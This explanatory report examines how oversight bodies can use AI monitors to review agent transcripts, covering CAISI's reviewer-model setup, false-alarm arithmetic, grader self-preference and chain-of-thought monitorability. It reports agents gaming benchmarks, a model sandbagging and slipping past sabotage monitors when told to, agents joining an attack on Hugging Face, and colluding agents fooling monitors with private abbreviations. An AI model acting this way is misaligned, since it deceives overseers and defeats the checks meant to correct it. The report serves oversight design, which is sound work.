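A monitor starts with a record, such as one transcript. CAISI's tool adds the rules of the task, the intended solution and examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating. Three reviewer models read all of this. Each rates from 1 to 10 how confident it is that cheating occurred, gives its reasons and lists the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI then averages the three scores.

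The testers then choose a threshold. CAISI reported cases with an average score of 5 or more. If one reviewer gives a transcript 10, which indicates certainty, and the other two give it 2, the average is 4.7 and the transcript falls below the threshold. A lower threshold catches more real cases but flags more harmless ones. CAISI advises starting with "overzealous" reviewers and reducing the false alarms later.

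People read the flagged records and decide which ones show real problems. They also need to read some of the unflagged records to find problems the monitor missed.

Suppose officials have 70,000 messages, about the number on the agents' message board in the Hugging Face incident, and 1 in 1,000 is serious. That makes 70 serious messages and 69,930 harmless ones. A good monitor catches 95% of the serious messages and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

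70 × 0.95 = 66.5 and 69,930 × 0.01 ≈ 699

The monitor flags about 766 messages, only about 9% of them serious, and misses three or four serious ones. At a minute each, a person can read the flagged messages in 13 hours, compared with 1,167 hours for the whole board. Even at ten minutes each, enough time to look at the surrounding messages, the work takes about three weeks.

The 1-in-1,000 rate is an assumption, and serious messages were probably much more common on the real board, since about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The table shows how the same monitor would perform at other rates. The first rate is the highest share of cheating that CAISI found, and the third rate matches the lowest.

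| Serious messages | Number in 70,000 | Messages flagged | Flags that are real | Serious messages missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.8% | 3,360 | 3,858 | 83% | 168 |
| 1% | 700 | 1,358 | 49% | 35 |
| 0.1% | 70 | 766 | 9% | 3 or 4 |
| 0.01% | 7 | 707 | 1% | 0 or 1 |

The monitor has the same error rates in every row. When serious messages are rare, false alarms outnumber them because there are so many harmless messages to misjudge. For the same reason, a high score in a validation study can mislead. This monitor would have an F1 score of 0.97 on a test set in which half the messages are serious, but 0.16 on the 70,000 messages of which 70 are serious.

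Reducing false alarms raises the share of flags that are real far more than catching the last few serious messages does. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless messages instead of 1%, that share would rise from about 9% to almost half. Catching 99% of serious messages instead of 95% would leave it at about 9%.

A second, slower check of the flagged messages can have a similar effect. If it keeps 95% of the serious ones and removes 95% of the false alarms, people receive about 98 messages, of which 63 are serious. The two checks together miss about seven serious messages, twice as many as the first alone. Officials would probably accept the extra misses when checking a company's full records, because a 1% false-alarm rate on a billion runs produces ten million flags. At ten minutes each, reading them would take 800 people working full-time for a year.

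About 69,200 messages remain unflagged, and three or four of them are serious, so a random check of 300 has only a 1.5% chance of including any of those. Officials would learn more by planting messages they know are serious. If they planted 200 and the monitor caught 190, they could be fairly confident that it catches between 91% and 97% of messages like those. Planted messages can't show how the monitor handles a kind of misconduct nobody has thought of, so some random reading is still worthwhile.

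These calculations also treat the monitor's mistakes as independent, but a group of agents using the same private abbreviations could fool the monitor hundreds of times in the same way.

### Agreement with people

Researchers test graders by comparing their marks with human experts' marks. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites an influential 2023 study which found that graders usually agreed with people, but tended to favor longer answers and to be influenced by the order of the answers. UK AISI published a statistical method for measuring such problems in July 2025, according to its *Science of Evaluations*. Such methods estimate how much of a mark comes from the answer itself and how much from the grader's biases, such as general strictness or a preference for length.

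Agreement depends a lot on the task. *CAREBench* (2026) tests whether models respond safely on matters involving children and uses three AI models as judges. When the researchers gave the judges equal weight, the panel's agreement with human annotators had a kappa of 0.50. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

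If chance alone would produce 60% agreement, a kappa of 0.50 means the panel and the people agreed 80% of the time. Agreement improved when the researchers gave some judges more weight. But an oversight body that relied on such a panel without human review would still get many cases wrong by its own experts' standards.

The human labels aren't perfect either. Dubois and colleagues recommend several human raters for subjective questions, such as how harmful an answer is, because people disagree and have biases. If two experts often disagree about transcripts, a grader can't match both.

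### Favoring models from the same family

An AI grader can match human judgments on average and still grade its own developer's models too leniently. Studies from 2026 differ on how common this is.

The clearest evidence that AI judges favor their own answers comes from medical questions. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every AI judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges ranked them. This comparison is fairer than counting how often a judge picks itself, since a judge may pick its own answer because it is the best. The Qwen model's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, yet Qwen ranked them higher than the rest of the panel did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges were mostly responding to the answers themselves.

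*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) also found that all the models tested favored their own answers, though GPT-4o did so only slightly. Its evidence that models favor others in the same family is weaker. Among models based on Qwen, nine of 12 comparisons showed this preference, but 12 coin tosses would produce nine or more heads about 7% of the time.

Two studies from June found little or no family bias. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), three models answered the same questions, and the researchers adjusted the judges' scores for human opinion and for the scores given by judges from other families. The remaining family effects were no larger than 0.035 standard deviations, which chance could easily explain. *CAREBench* found no strong pattern except when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged alone. That model was also the least consistent judge and the furthest from the human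 annotators.

An oversight body should treat family bias as a real possibility and measure it for each task. Most of this research tests which of several answers a judge prefers, whereas a monitor has to notice misconduct in a long transcript. *CAREBench* comes closest to monitoring, because its judges decide whether a response is unacceptable, and it found little bias. Even a small bias could matter if a model's score is near the threshold for approval.

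### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

AI can also do some of the research that oversight depends on. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could find ways to train bad behavior out of other models (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). The work was part of an Anthropic fellowship program, and the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

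The study covered ten problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel on a small open-weight model for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It could then see the other agents' results and try again.

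The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behavior a method had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improved from 0.40 to 0.85 would have closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if the model fails to improve on even one of them. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They also hid one benchmark from the agents.

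The agents' best methods improved behavior on all ten problems, including on the secret benchmarks, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the problems, 28 human safety researchers also proposed ideas, each spending up to eight hours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea every time. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

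The comparison with people is skewed in the agents' favor, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Only the agents could try again after seeing their scores. Their result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with an average of 20% for the human proposals. However, the agents' method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

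In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training examples for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 improved its examples using the same auditing tool that the researchers used for the final comparison, which probably helped its score. The two models were also only two points apart on the capability index the researchers used (156 and 158), so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model could correct a much stronger one.

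A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score better by chance. Others had imitated the benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported result. But the monitor ran on Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, and the study doesn't establish how many cheats the monitor missed.

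The first version of the paper, published on Anthropic's blog, was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title describes the results better because it drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". The agents need a benchmark to improve against, so they can't work on a danger that nobody knows how to measure.

An oversight body could use such agents to check cheaply whether a developer's fix still works on other models and tests. It could also write the benchmarks and keep them secret, which requires far fewer people than doing the research. Both would give the government an independent check on research that companies increasingly automate.

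### Written reasoning as evidence

Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that its monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its chain of thought. It warns that future models may not. A month later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was already less likely to reveal its intentions this way.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's safety report, which calls the decline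 in monitorability "substantial".

Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to hide its behavior, so it shows what the model can do rather than what it usually does. OpenAI also considers Astra better behaved than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior. But flags can fall because a model misbehaves less or because its misbehavior has become harder to see, and a government that received only the number of flags couldn't tell which.

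Officials can look at an agent's actions as well as its reasoning. Opening a network connection or using a password leaves a record on other computers, whatever the agent writes about it. But such records show less about the agent's motive than its reasoning does. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

OpenAI now runs monitors on all of Astra's work with tools, including work for outside customers, and says this takes significant computing power. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the internal system alerts people who can stop a run. No government can watch the model this closely with its own equipment, because the records and computers belong to OpenAI.

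### Tools from the companies under review

The AI models that are best at reading difficult transcripts usually come from the companies that oversight bodies are supposed to check. CAISI doesn't name the three models its monitor uses, but the refusal scanner in the joint guide used a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident relied on AI agents and free computing credits.

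A monitor built on a company's model carries risks besides bias toward that company's own models. If the monitor runs on the company's computers, the company may learn what officials look for. It could also raise the price, change the model or withdraw it. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable in June 2026, Anthropic shut the model off for everyone, so an official monitor built on it would have stopped working for more than two weeks. A political dispute with the company could also shut down a monitor.

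Using several suppliers is the easiest protection, and CAISI already combines several reviewer models. Suppose three monitors each catch 95% of serious messages and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, and officials read only what at least two of them flag. If the monitors' mistakes were independent, the 766 flags in the earlier example would fall to about 90, more than three-quarters of them real, and the panel would usually miss at most one serious message. If all three made the same mistakes, the panel would do no better than one monitor. Real models fall somewhere between these two cases, since companies train them on similar material. Agreement among AI judges is also not the same as agreement with people, a point made in the full title of *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*.

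Confidentiality limits this approach. A developer that lends the government an unreleased model won't want the transcripts sent to a rival's computers, and officials can't send classified tests to an ordinary commercial service.

A model that the government runs on its own computers avoids both problems. Officials can download an open-weight model, and nobody can then withdraw it or see how they use it. It also stays the same until they change it, which is an advantage because Dubois and colleagues advise retesting a scanner whenever its underlying model changes. The main drawback is quality. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind the best American models, and a weaker monitor may miss what a stronger agent is doing. For simple signs such as refusals or forbidden network connections, an older model may be good enough. The government would still need computers and engineers,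 which would strain CAISI's present budget.

Published error rates would let outsiders judge any of these monitors. An oversight body could report how many serious cases its monitor caught in a test, how many harmless ones it flagged, which model it used and who supplied the correct labels. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends keeping the grader's input, rubric and decision with each record so that others can find mistakes later. CAISI recommended sharing review methods in 2025, before the White House told it to stop publishing its assessments. While publication is halted, congressional staff with security clearances could at least receive the figures.

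None of these protections works without people who can recognize a serious case, because someone has to label the test messages, preferably without seeing how the monitor classified them. In their example, Dubois and colleagues chose to check a quarter of the data by hand. Checking a quarter of 70,000 messages at a minute each would take 292 hours, which is about seven weeks of work for one person or a day for a team of forty.

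The people who review flags need testing too. When nine out of ten flags are false, reviewers can easily get used to dismissing them. An oversight body could plant test cases to see whether reviewers still catch the serious ones, and have a second person recheck some of the dismissed flags. A body that can fund only one protection should start with these checks, because it needs the results to decide whether a second supplier or its own model would be an improvement.
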